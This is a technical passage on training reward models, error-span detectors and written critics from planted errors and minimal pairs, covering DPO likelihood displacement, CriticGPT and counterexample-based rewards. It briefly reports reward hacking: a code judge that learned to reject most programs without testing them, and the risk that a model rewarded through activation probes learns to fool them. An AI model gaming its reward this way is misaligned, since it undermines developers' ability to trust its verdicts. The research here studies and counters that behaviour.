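The first sum covers the original pairs and the rewritten ones. The second covers the ties, whose two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, and λ sets how much they count. Srivastava and colleagues used λ = 1. A tie contributes 0.69 when its scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pulls the scores together. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would push them apart. The stated aim requires a plus.)

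A filter then removes pairs that are already easy. Srivastava and colleagues trained a baseline model on the original data and recorded its probability that the second answer in each new pair is better. The target is 1 if that answer is better, 0 if it is worse and 0.5 for a tie, and they kept a pair only if the probability differed from the target by more than 0.2. For example, the insulin pair stays if the baseline gives the correct answer a 55% chance of being better, but not if it gives it 85%. A tie stays only if the baseline prefers one answer by more than 70 to 30. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original. Like any selection of examples that a grader gets wrong, this filter may raise the share of wrong labels. A language model checks the rewritten answers, but only before the filter.

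The reported gains are up to 5.4 percentage points on average across RewardBench, 13.2 on Safety and 7.2 on Reasoning. The results table gives slightly lower figures of 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1. These are gains over RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions, and they come from a model that reads both answers together and picks one. Such a model can compare "1922" with "1923" directly, whereas a reward model with one score per answer never sees the two side by side. With one score per answer, the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, gained 2.0 points over RRM instead of 5.3, but the two smaller models gained 1.0 to 1.5 points more than when they read both answers together:

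| Base model | Original data only | RRM | Crome | Gain over RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 5.5 |

Safety scores improved the most and the most consistently, by 6.5 to 10.9 points. On Chat-Hard, which has difficult pairs of ordinary answers, the two larger models did slightly worse than with RRM.

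Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways of making ties, and every version with ties did better than the version without. One used paraphrases of the same answer, which are neutral edits. Another rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one but kept its original style. Placing both answers under an unrelated question gave the best RewardBench average, probably in part because it needs no rewriting. A paraphrase can change a fact by accident, and the tie label would then teach the model to accept the change. The version that matched content but kept the style did best on reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes such as paraphrases and typing errors alter a model's rankings.

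The quality of the editor also matters. The model that reads both answers beat RRM by 5.3 points when Gemini wrote the new pairs, but by only 2.6 points when Gemma-3-27B wrote them.

Crome's pairs differ in one quality, but often in several details. In a published example about global warming, the edit that weakens accuracy replaces the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they "make the sky brighter". It also introduces the claim that cleared land "becomes smoother" and attributes warming to a single major cause instead of many. The instructions for checking these edits require the quality to be "noticeably weakened, not subtly reduced". An answer with one wrong date among forty correct claims might therefore fail the check, although this task needs such examples.

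### When both answers become less likely

Developers can also train on preference pairs without a separate score layer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to a language model's own probabilities. The score of an answer is

r = β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β is a constant. DPO normally trains models to write better answers, but the score can also serve as a grade.

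The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the bad one's likelihood falls more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the good answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They trained small models on a single question with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the average probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, and much of that probability went to "Yes".

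This can happen because an update moves the model's internal state toward whatever distinguishes the good word from the bad one. Features that the two words share cancel out, and a third word may match the remaining direction better than the good word does. Suppose a model has written "Thompson received the first injection in" and is choosing the next word. With invented numbers, one update might add 1 to the raw score of "1922", nothing to that of "1923" and 3 to that of "Montreal":

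| Next word | Probability before | Probability after | DPO score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 50% | 36% | −0.33 |
| 1923 | 40% | 11% | −1.33 |
| Montreal | 10% | 53% | +1.67 |

The model's probability for 1922 has risen relative to 1923, as intended, but the correct word has become less likely and a different error is now the most likely choice.

*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall with nearly identical answers. The models write commands for other software, and a wrong command often differs from the right one in a single parameter. During DPO training, the gradient shrank toward zero and the probabilities of both the correct and incorrect commands fell.

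A small number of changed words is not enough to predict the effect. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by how much editing would turn one answer into the other, the closest pairs showed no consistent fall in the probability of the good answer. A measure based on the model's representations at every token predicted the fall much better. In a separate experiment on refusing unsafe requests, removing the pairs that this measure rated most similar prevented harmful displacement. With minimal pairs, though, that might discard the examples that developers made on purpose. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the good answer helped less, but would let developers keep those pairs.

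None of this affects a reward model with its own score layer, because it doesn't need to assign a high probability to any text. Even a grader that uses DPO scores can rank answers it could never write. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained one to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but could not produce any valid routes.

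A DPO grader can misjudge answers outside its training pair. In the table above, it would score "Montreal" well above the correct date. Razin, Lin and colleagues found this kind of failure with short statements of agreement and disagreement. Their DPO graders ranked every pair correctly in the original wording but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs, while models with a score layer ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. A DPO grader trained on "in January 1922" could similarly give a low score to a correct answer because it says "in the first month of 1922".

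The contrast was less extreme with ordinary data. In tests on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, score-layer models did better on paraphrases and translations, but DPO graders did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that, among models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, DPO scores were consistently less accurate than those of separately trained reward models. A separate score layer therefore seems the safer choice for minimal pairs. Displacement matters most if the grader has to write its verdict, because the correct verdict can then become less likely.

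### What one score leaves out

The two answers in a minimal pair differ in only one detail, so the pair teaches the reward model nothing about the parts they share. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on their pairs of correct and faulty commands, and it was accurate in both training and evaluation. Yet it gave a high score to an output with broken formatting and unrelated program code. When they used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trained model's F1 for choosing the right tool and parameters was 1.2% on one benchmark, compared with 52.3% for a method that used the same faulty commands without a reward model. The reward model may not be the only reason for the failure, but developers should probably mix minimal pairs with ordinary ones so that the reward model also learns to reject obviously bad answers.

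A correct ranking doesn't show which detail caused it. A model may score the 1922 version higher because it has learned the correct date or because the edit left a trace. A developer can test this by changing one detail at a time and scoring the answer again. An answer with forty claims needs at least forty more scores, and someone has to supply a plausible alternative for each claim. A drop in score would still show only that the model scores the original wording higher, not that the alternative is false.

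Neither NormBT nor Crome has been tested on long answers with a single factual error. The closest evidence for NormBT comes from short programs with one wrong symbol. RewardBench, the main test for both methods, has no category for factual accuracy. The two methods' results support giving close pairs more weight and adding ties, but they don't show how often either method would catch a wrong date such as "January 1923" in a 600-word answer.

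## Training a detector that marks the wrong words

The insulin pair gives a reward model one label, for which answer is better. It gives a span detector about 600, one per word, because comparing the texts shows which words the editor changed. These labels require no extra annotation, but only one of them is "wrong", so developers have to keep the detector from learning to label every word correct.

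### Word labels from two aligned texts

A program lines up the edited answer with the original and labels each word of the edited answer 1 if it changed and 0 if it didn't:

| Thompson | received | the | first | injection | in | January | 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) trained detectors this way for machine translations and news summaries. They removed random words from a correct text and had the language model BART fill the gaps without access to the source. They then computed the edit distance between the two texts, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. They labeled a word 1 if it had to be replaced or deleted to restore the original.

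Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are sometimes wrong. If BART writes "got" instead of "received", the new word gets a 1 even though the sentence is still true. The opposite mistake happens when an edit only removes words. Changing "Insulin is not a cure" to "Insulin is a cure" adds no new word, so every word of the false sentence gets a 0. Developers could give a 1 to the words on either side of the gap.

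The detector is usually a language model that outputs a probability p for each word (in practice, each token) that the word is wrong. Training minimises the average cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of words and y is a word's label. A probability of 0.9 for "1923" adds 0.11 to the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the detector the original text during training, but hid 30% to 50% of its words so that the detector couldn't find the changes just by comparing the two versions and ignoring the source. On outputs that people had annotated, F1 ranged from 42% to 66%. On summaries, the detectors scored only 2 to 4 points higher than a rule that flags any word without a synonym in the article. They also flagged too many words in the summaries, 49% to 58% compared with the 38% to 53% that annotators had marked.

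### One wrong word in 600

Those summaries came from old systems and were full of errors. In the insulin answer, only one word in 600 is wrong, so a detector that flags nothing is right on 99.8% of words. Errors can be almost as sparse in practice. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports that in a set of answers by a Mistral model, 57 of 11,914 tokens (0.48%) began an error.

The loss pushes the detector toward flagging nothing. During training, each word's raw score moves down or up in proportion to p − y. If every word starts at a probability of 0.5, 599 words push the probabilities down and only "1923" pushes them up. As long as the detector can't tell the words apart, it minimises the loss by giving each one a probability of 1/600, far below a cutoff of 0.5.

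A common remedy is to multiply the loss on wrong words by a weight, w. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, sets the weight to the ratio of correct to wrong tokens in the training data. For the insulin answer, that would be 599. But weighting also inflates the detector's probabilities. If a word's real chance of being wrong is q, a well-trained detector gives it

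p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

At a cutoff of 0.5, it then flags every word for which q is above 1/(1 + w):

| Weight on wrong words | Chance of error above which a word is flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 599 | 0.17% |

With a weight of 599, the detector would flag Thompson's age even if the chance of an error were only 1%. Developers can avoid this by raising the cutoff or choosing a smaller weight. Zhou and colleagues used a weight of 2 when they trained a similar detector to find mistranslated words.

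Weighting seems to do more than shift the cutoff. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* compares weighted and unweighted training for TokenHD, a detector of errors in mathematical solutions. Both versions accepted about 96% of the tokens in clean solutions, but the weighted one had a higher F1 on faulty solutions in all four test collections. Taken literally, though, the published formula would prevent the detector from learning anything from clean answers, because it weights an answer's correct tokens by the share of wrong tokens in that answer, which is zero when the answer is clean.

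*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* gives names, dates and other entities ten times the weight of the surrounding words, whether they are right or wrong. This focuses training on the entities without biasing the detector towards marking them right or wrong. The method also adds a loss term based on the highest predicted probability of error within each labelled phrase. If annotators marked "January 1923" as wrong but only the year is wrong, a high probability on "1923" alone keeps this term low. If the phrase is correct, the term is low only when every word in it has a low probability.

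Labelling sentences instead of words also reduces the imbalance. If the insulin answer has 30 sentences, one label in 30 is positive instead of one in 600. But a flag then covers the whole sentence, so if the sentence with the wrong date also gives Thompson's correct age, the detector flags both.

None of these remedies teaches a detector that some answers contain no errors, so the training data also needs clean answers. *SHAM-Bench* reports that a detector marked too much in answers with few errors when 96% of its training examples were faulty.

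### Three detectors trained on edited answers

Developers can also avoid word-by-word labels by training a model to quote only what is wrong. The correct output is a short quotation for the edited insulin answer and an empty list for the clean version. The quotation has to be specific, such as "January 1923", because "1923" also appears in the answer as the correct year of the Nobel Prize.

Three recent systems produce written output of this kind. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general detector trained for tasks ranging from summaries to mathematics. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to check summaries against a source document, sentence by sentence. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) includes program code and the output of software tools. All three used language models to plant the errors, and *Beyond Document Grounding*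 also used existing collections of model answers.

| | Xu and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Kovács and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of detector | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Training examples | About 90,000 | 15,660 | About 145,000 |
| Clean examples | About a third | 22% | Half of the newly made ones |
| Output | One of 11 error types, one wrong span, corrected text | For each sentence: evidence, verdict, error type, reason and correction | All wrong spans, each with a type |
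| Finding the error | Word F1 of 76%, on faulty texts only | Right sentence and right type in 88% of cases, averaged over types | Character F1 of 69% |
| Clean texts flagged | 14% | 12% | Not reported |

The scores for finding errors measure different things on different texts, so they don't show which detector is best. The false alarm rates on clean texts are easier to compare. Both are high for an automatic filter, because it would reject about one good answer in eight.

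The detector of Xu and colleagues can mark only one span per text. This suits a minimal pair, but an answer with both a wrong date and a wrong prizewinner would have to be split up first. The detector's weakness on facts is a bigger problem. Their scheme would class the wrong date in the insulin answer as a "factual recall error", and the detector correctly identified only 32% of the 66 test examples of that type, often labelling the others as clean. Adding a retrieved Wikipedia passage raised F1 for this type only from 36% to 38%. It helped much more with errors such as confusing two people or periods, where F1 rose from 27% to 52%. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to missing background knowledge. Training the detector on a label that marks "1923" as wrong gives it little of the knowledge it needs to check other answers.

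Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the detector a source document. They also tested which parts of its written analysis matter. Balanced accuracy, averaged over six error types and "no error", was 91% for the version based on Llama 3.1. It fell to 75% without the reason and correction, 70% without the quoted evidence, and 61% without the sentence-by-sentence format. The model seems to benefit from writing down a comparison before giving its verdict.

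Bai and colleagues also trained a version on the same examples with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". Its average score on six other collections was 70%, compared with 84% for the full version. They take this as evidence that detailed error types help. But the simpler version also lacked the written analysis, so the error types may not have caused the difference.

Kovács and colleagues took the most care over the position of the error. In their general prompt, they ask the editing model to make one or two changes, each as small as possible, and to return the original and replacement words. A program makes the replacement, so they know the exact position without aligning two texts. If the model invents a function name inside a line of code, they label only the name. The program rejects edits that change nothing, cover too much text or contain hints such as the word "incorrect".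 About half of the attempted code edits passed.

They also kept the detector's prompt from revealing the label. For code, the prompt asks for a short explanation of each error. If this request appeared only in the faulty examples, the detector could learn to report an error whenever the prompt contained the request, so the clean examples include it too. However, the dataset doesn't contain minimal pairs for code, because it doesn't match the clean and faulty versions of the same answer.

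On code, the trained detector found 61% of the wrong characters, and 60% of the characters it marked were in fact wrong. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model without this training, found 59% of the wrong characters, but only 13% of what it marked was in fact wrong. Nemotron often treated correct new code as invented because the code wasn't in the existing files. The comparison is direct evidence that training on small planted errors can reduce false flags, although the test errors came from the same editing process as the training errors.

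Careful editing still leaves wrong labels. Bai and colleagues had people check 100 training examples. In 11, a sentence labelled as supported contained an error that predated the editing, and in 3, a sentence labelled as wrong was correct. When Xu and colleagues reviewed a sample of their own data, only 66% of the examples met all their criteria, including the right error type. Kovács and colleagues reviewed 2,038 code examples for their test set and narrowed the marked text in 235 places.

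### Labelling errors that models make on their own

TokenHD is trained on errors that GPT-4o-mini made on its own while solving mathematical problems. Four other models each reviewed every solution several times, quoting every error they found. Each token's label is therefore a fraction instead of 0 or 1, based on how often the models flagged it.

The models differ in reliability, so the developers fitted a weight for each one on a small set of solutions labelled by the stronger models GPT-5 and o3. The weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, leaving almost nothing for the fourth model. If o4-mini flags a token every time, GPT-4.1 half the time and the others never, the weighted label is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, whereas a simple average would be 0.375. When the labels from GPT-5 and o3 were used as the reference, the weighted labels had an F1 of 78% on faulty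 solutions and simple averages had 60%.

Only 64% of the quotations could be found verbatim in the solution, because the models had changed formulas or line breaks. Another model corrected the quotations, which raised the share to 98%.

The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 65% on faulty solutions to one set of problems, Math-500. It beat three of the four models that had supplied its labels, without having to write any reasoning. On clean solutions it accepted 98.7% of tokens. The other 1.3% would be about eight tokens in a 600-token answer, and a single flag is enough to reject the whole answer. The paper doesn't report how many clean solutions had at least one flag.

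Each source of labels has its own weaknesses:

| | Planted errors | Errors found by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | Whatever the editor was asked to make | Whatever the answering model gets wrong |
| Position | Known from the edit | Estimated, with unclear boundaries |
| Errors labelled as correct | Those already in the original answer | Those that the labelling models miss |
| Correct text labelled as wrong | Edits that are still true | False alarms by the labelling models |
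| Main cost | Checking the original and the edit | Several critiques of every answer |

In mathematics, the final answer can also reveal errors that the labelling models missed. TokenHD discarded solutions whose final answer was wrong but in which the models had found no error. Most factual writing, such as an essay on insulin, has no final answer to check. If none of the labelling models has learned when Thompson received his injection, they may all accept the wrong date "January 1923", and the detector will learn that it is correct. Planting errors avoids this problem because the editor has the original text.

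A detector trained on natural labels can also do poorly on material it wasn't trained on. TokenHD, when trained only on mathematics, had an F1 of 49% on one set of programming problems. Adding code to the training data raised this to 74%, but the share of tokens accepted in clean programs fell from 99% to 95%.

### Reading a model's activations and rewarding corrections

A detector doesn't have to work from the text alone. It can also use a language model's internal representation of each token, called its activations. A small classifier, or probe, estimates from them whether the token is part of an error. In the simplest case, the probe works like a reward model's score layer, but it takes each token's activations h and turns the result into a probability:

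p = σ(v · h + b)

Developers train the probe with the same cross-entropy loss as before. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. They can also detect signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the wording.

Planted errors may be less suitable for training probes. If a model assigns a high probability to "1922", its activations may be unusual when it processes "1923" instead, and a probe could learn to detect that the date was unlikely. When a model generates a wrong date itself, it often assigned that date a high probability, so this signal might be missing.

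In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on a model's own errors. They asked the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the factual claims and checked them by web search. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false.

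When the second probe gives a claim a probability above 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. In the insulin answer, the model could withdraw the date or replace it with January 1922. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the response solved the problem. The reward for reinforcement learning is their estimate multiplied by scores for readability and relevance, so the model is rewarded for how it responds to a flag rather than for getting fewer flags.

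The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This included generating 32 possible responses to each flag and using the probes to choose one. Prasad and colleagues split the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
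| Retractions and corrections fix the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Users who run the trained model without the detector keep only the first part. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% when it used the detector and wrote its own corrections into the text, so a good share of the benefit came without reinforcement learning. The number of claims per answer hardly changed in the trained model (63.4, compared with 63.6). With corrections in the text, it fell to 59.1, which suggests slightly more cautious writing.

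The detector caught 56% of the false claims, and 15% of its flags fell on correct claims. Gemini supplied the labels for both training and evaluation, so these figures don't count errors that Gemini missed. Prasad and colleagues also checked results by hand.

Rewarding a model through probes on its own activations could teach it to change those activations instead of its answers. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model. The trained model could still learn to write text that misleads the copy. They found no sign of this during 360 training steps, but warn that it might appear with longer training. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini search the web each time.

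A model often fails to fix an error even after a detector finds it. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Results were similar in mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini fixed 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when TokenHD marked the suspected errors. Even with the reference marks, it fixed only 20.3%.

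## Training a critic that describes the error in writing

Marking the suspected errors did little to help GPT-4o-mini correct its mathematics, possibly because a mark shows only where an error is. A critic also explains what is wrong.

A critic could word the point that the insulin answer misdates the first injection in many ways, so a program can't grade a critique by comparing it word by word with a correct one. A critique can also give the correct date and then add a false complaint about Thompson's age. Planted errors make critiques easier to judge, because whoever changed the date can check whether the critique mentions it.

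### CriticGPT and its inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used planted errors in this way in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that reviewed short pieces of Python code. It took a question and an answer, quoted passages from the answer and commented on what was wrong with each.

Most of the training data came from code that ChatGPT had written and contractors had then altered. The contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. McAleese and colleagues also asked them to run an existing critic three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The rule mainly removes easy bugs, since a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time would still pass in about half of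 cases (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). The researchers updated the critic twice while collecting the data, so some of the bugs were checked against an early version of CriticGPT.

The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed another serious problem and whether it contained an invented bug or a nitpick (a trivial complaint). A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

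The inserted bug affected the reward only through people's rankings, which it made more consistent. Two contractors comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated code often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed much more often when they had a description of an inserted bug. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons from unaltered code, those critics performed far worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the less consistent rankings produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 rather than people judged this experiment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

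To test CriticGPT on natural errors, McAleese and colleagues used bugs that a contractor had already noticed in code written by ChatGPT. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the library being used.

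A preferred critique can still contain false complaints. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT's, but many more than people's. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. The edited critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone, and had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own.

McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless.

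The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% covers all the answers in the second check. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers rated flawless, it would have found serious problems in 6% of them, the same share as the second rater. Seeing a critique may also have made the contractors more likely to mark an answer down. In the other 76% of flagged cases, they did not confirm a serious problem, so a system that rejected every answer CriticGPT flagged would have discarded many acceptable ones.

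The critiques did not always help people. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. An early critic made no significant difference to their accuracy.

A written critique can nevertheless reveal errors that a single score misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate whether code was sound or altered. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics mentioned the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Part of the difference may be that a critique can contain several comments, any of which might name the bug.

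### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT wrote short critiques with relatively few false complaints, but on naturally occurring bugs these could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure that adjusts critique length without retraining the critic.

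The search begins by adding the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then adds another opening mark to each and samples four new continuations from each, repeating this until it has completed four rounds. This gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest total:

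total = reward score + b × number of quoted passages

The bonus b determines how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose that it has to choose between two critiques of the insulin answer, with invented scores:

| Passages criticised | Reward score | Total with b = 0.1 | Total with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong date | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| The wrong date, Thompson's age and the Nobel Prize | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

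The search returns the accurate critique when the bonus is smaller, but switches to the critique with two false complaints when the bonus is larger. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of b, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Their standard version averaged four. That setting would work poorly for an answer with one wrong detail, because most of the comments would have to be about something else.

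They left open which balance between complete critiques and few false complaints would be best for training, because collecting data and training a separate model with the critic at each setting was too expensive. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of the two than the models could at any setting.

In later work at OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave precision (the share of comments that are correct) priority over recall (the share of real bugs found). They had trained a code reviewer as part of the Codex models and expected developers to ignore it if it raised too many false alarms. They wanted comments with a high expected value:

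P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

Here P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the time a correct comment saves, V is the time needed to check it, and F is the additional time lost to a false alarm. The value is positive when P is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). If checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, a comment that could save 100 minutes is worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. For a comment that could save only 15 minutes, the chance must be above 86%. A reviewer should therefore report a doubtful bug if it is serious but leave it out if it is minor.

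Developers can shift the balance between missed problems and false alarms by changing the instructions, which can range from reporting only the most certain and serious problems to listing everything. But Trębacz and colleagues also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code repository and run code. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. For factual answers, the equivalent would be to let the critic search for the date of Thompson's injection, which might help more than asking it to be more or less cautious.

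Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority for a grader that supplies rewards in training. They argue that it should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes it over-sensitive, and that it can use information about the task that a reviewer of real code doesn't have. They give no experiment to support this. False alarms that follow a pattern, such as a tendency to reject exact dates, may also do more harm than random ones.

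Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of precision, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written. Several times, she had dismissed a comment on her own old code and then found after an hour's work that it was right.

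Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows all the bugs in real code. The software company Datadog ran the reviewer on code changes that had passed human review and later caused incidents. According to OpenAI, Datadog's engineers confirmed that the reviewer's comments would have made a difference in roughly 22% of the incidents examined.

### Rewarding evidence as well as the verdict

CriticGPT's reward came from a model of human preferences. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the result directly, so developers can use simpler rewards. The simplest gives the critic a point whenever its verdict on the whole answer is correct, regardless of its explanation.

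Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tried this with a judge for competitive programming. The judge reads a problem and a program, runs its own tests and decides whether the program is correct. In the training data, 85% of the programs were wrong, so a judge that always answered "wrong" would average 0.85 points without examining anything.

The judge seems to have learned something close to this shortcut. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%.

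Deng and colleagues then changed the reward so that most of the credit for rejecting a program depended on evidence. The judge had to supply an input on which the program failed, called a counterexample:

| What the judge does with a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects it | 0.05 |
| Supplies test-generating code that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces an input that the problem allows | 0.10 |
| Produces an input that makes the program fail | 0.75 |
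| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Rejecting every program without evidence now earns only about 0.04 on average. Accepting a correct program earns 1 without evidence, because no single test can prove that a program always works. Deng and colleagues used this reward to train their final judge, ARBITER, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its accuracy on a benchmark with both correct and faulty programs rose from 71% to 87%. Across their tests, the share of faulty programs for which it found a working counterexample rose from 41% to 63%.

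ARBITER also writes a diagnosis, but is not rewarded for getting it right. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of these diagnoses and judged 83% correct. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that described a bug, 82% located its cause and 54% also stated the correct behaviour. Rewarding counterexamples therefore seems compatible with useful explanations, although the audit did not compare the judge before and after training. Of the 65 incorrect diagnoses, 37 gave no counterexample and described a bug in a program that had received full marks.

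The reward still makes it attractive to accept doubtful programs. If ARBITER can't break a program, rejecting it earns at most about 0.2, while accepting it earns 1 if the program is correct. To maximise its reward, it should accept the program unless it is more than roughly 80% sure that it is wrong. Deng and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program, which would lower that figure to a little under 60%. They reported precision and recall for accepted programs. Converted into error rates for whole programs, with J as defined earlier, their results are:

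| | Easy, no penalty | Easy, with penalty | Hard, no penalty | Hard, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | 1.1% | 0% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Over-rejection rate | 11.1% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 37.1% |
| J | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

On the hard problems, the penalty prevented 15 wrong acceptances among 420 faulty programs but caused 29 more wrong rejections among 210 correct ones. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final model, though they don't consider either setting best for every use.

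A factual critic has no exact equivalent of a failed test. Developers could require the critic to quote a document that dates the injection to January 1922, and a program could check that the quotation is genuine. Another model or a person would still have to check that the quotation contradicts the answer and that the document is reliable.

A reward for the verdict alone doesn't always fail. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained critics of mathematical solutions and kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. A critic that always gave the same verdict would be right only about half the time, so guessing was less rewarding than in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The results for a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B show how often the original model solved problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after revising its work in response to the critique:

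| Critic | Problems solved after revision |
|---|---|
| The original model criticises its own work | 14.5% |
| Trained to imitate good critiques | 15.0% |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts | 18.5% |
| Then given more training with the same reward | 19.6% |
| Or given more training that also rewarded successful revisions | 21.2% |

The imitation stage raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 52% to 81% but hardly improved the revisions. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to fix it. To train the critic in the last row, Tang and colleagues had the original model revise each solution eight times. If the critic had correctly rejected a faulty solution, they added the share of successful revisions to its reward.

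The critics also learned to locate errors without labels for individual steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can identify the wrong step in a mathematical solution, Tang and colleagues' stronger critic reached an average F1 of 77%, compared with 69% for the model it was based on. Rewarding successful revisions could be useful for factual critics too, since a vague remark about dates would be less likely than a specific one to lead the policy to "January 1922". But developers need to know the correct answer to tell whether a revision succeeded, and if the error was planted, they can compare the revision with the original text.

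### Rewarding caught errors and penalising harmful changes

A similar imbalance occurs when a critic gives a verdict on each sentence, because most sentences in a typical answer are true. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, using answers to everyday questions from a Chinese search engine. Annotators labelled about 93,000 sentences, of which 87% were correct. Unlike the code and mathematics experiments, this one used factual text with several claims, although the answers averaged only about 11 sentences.

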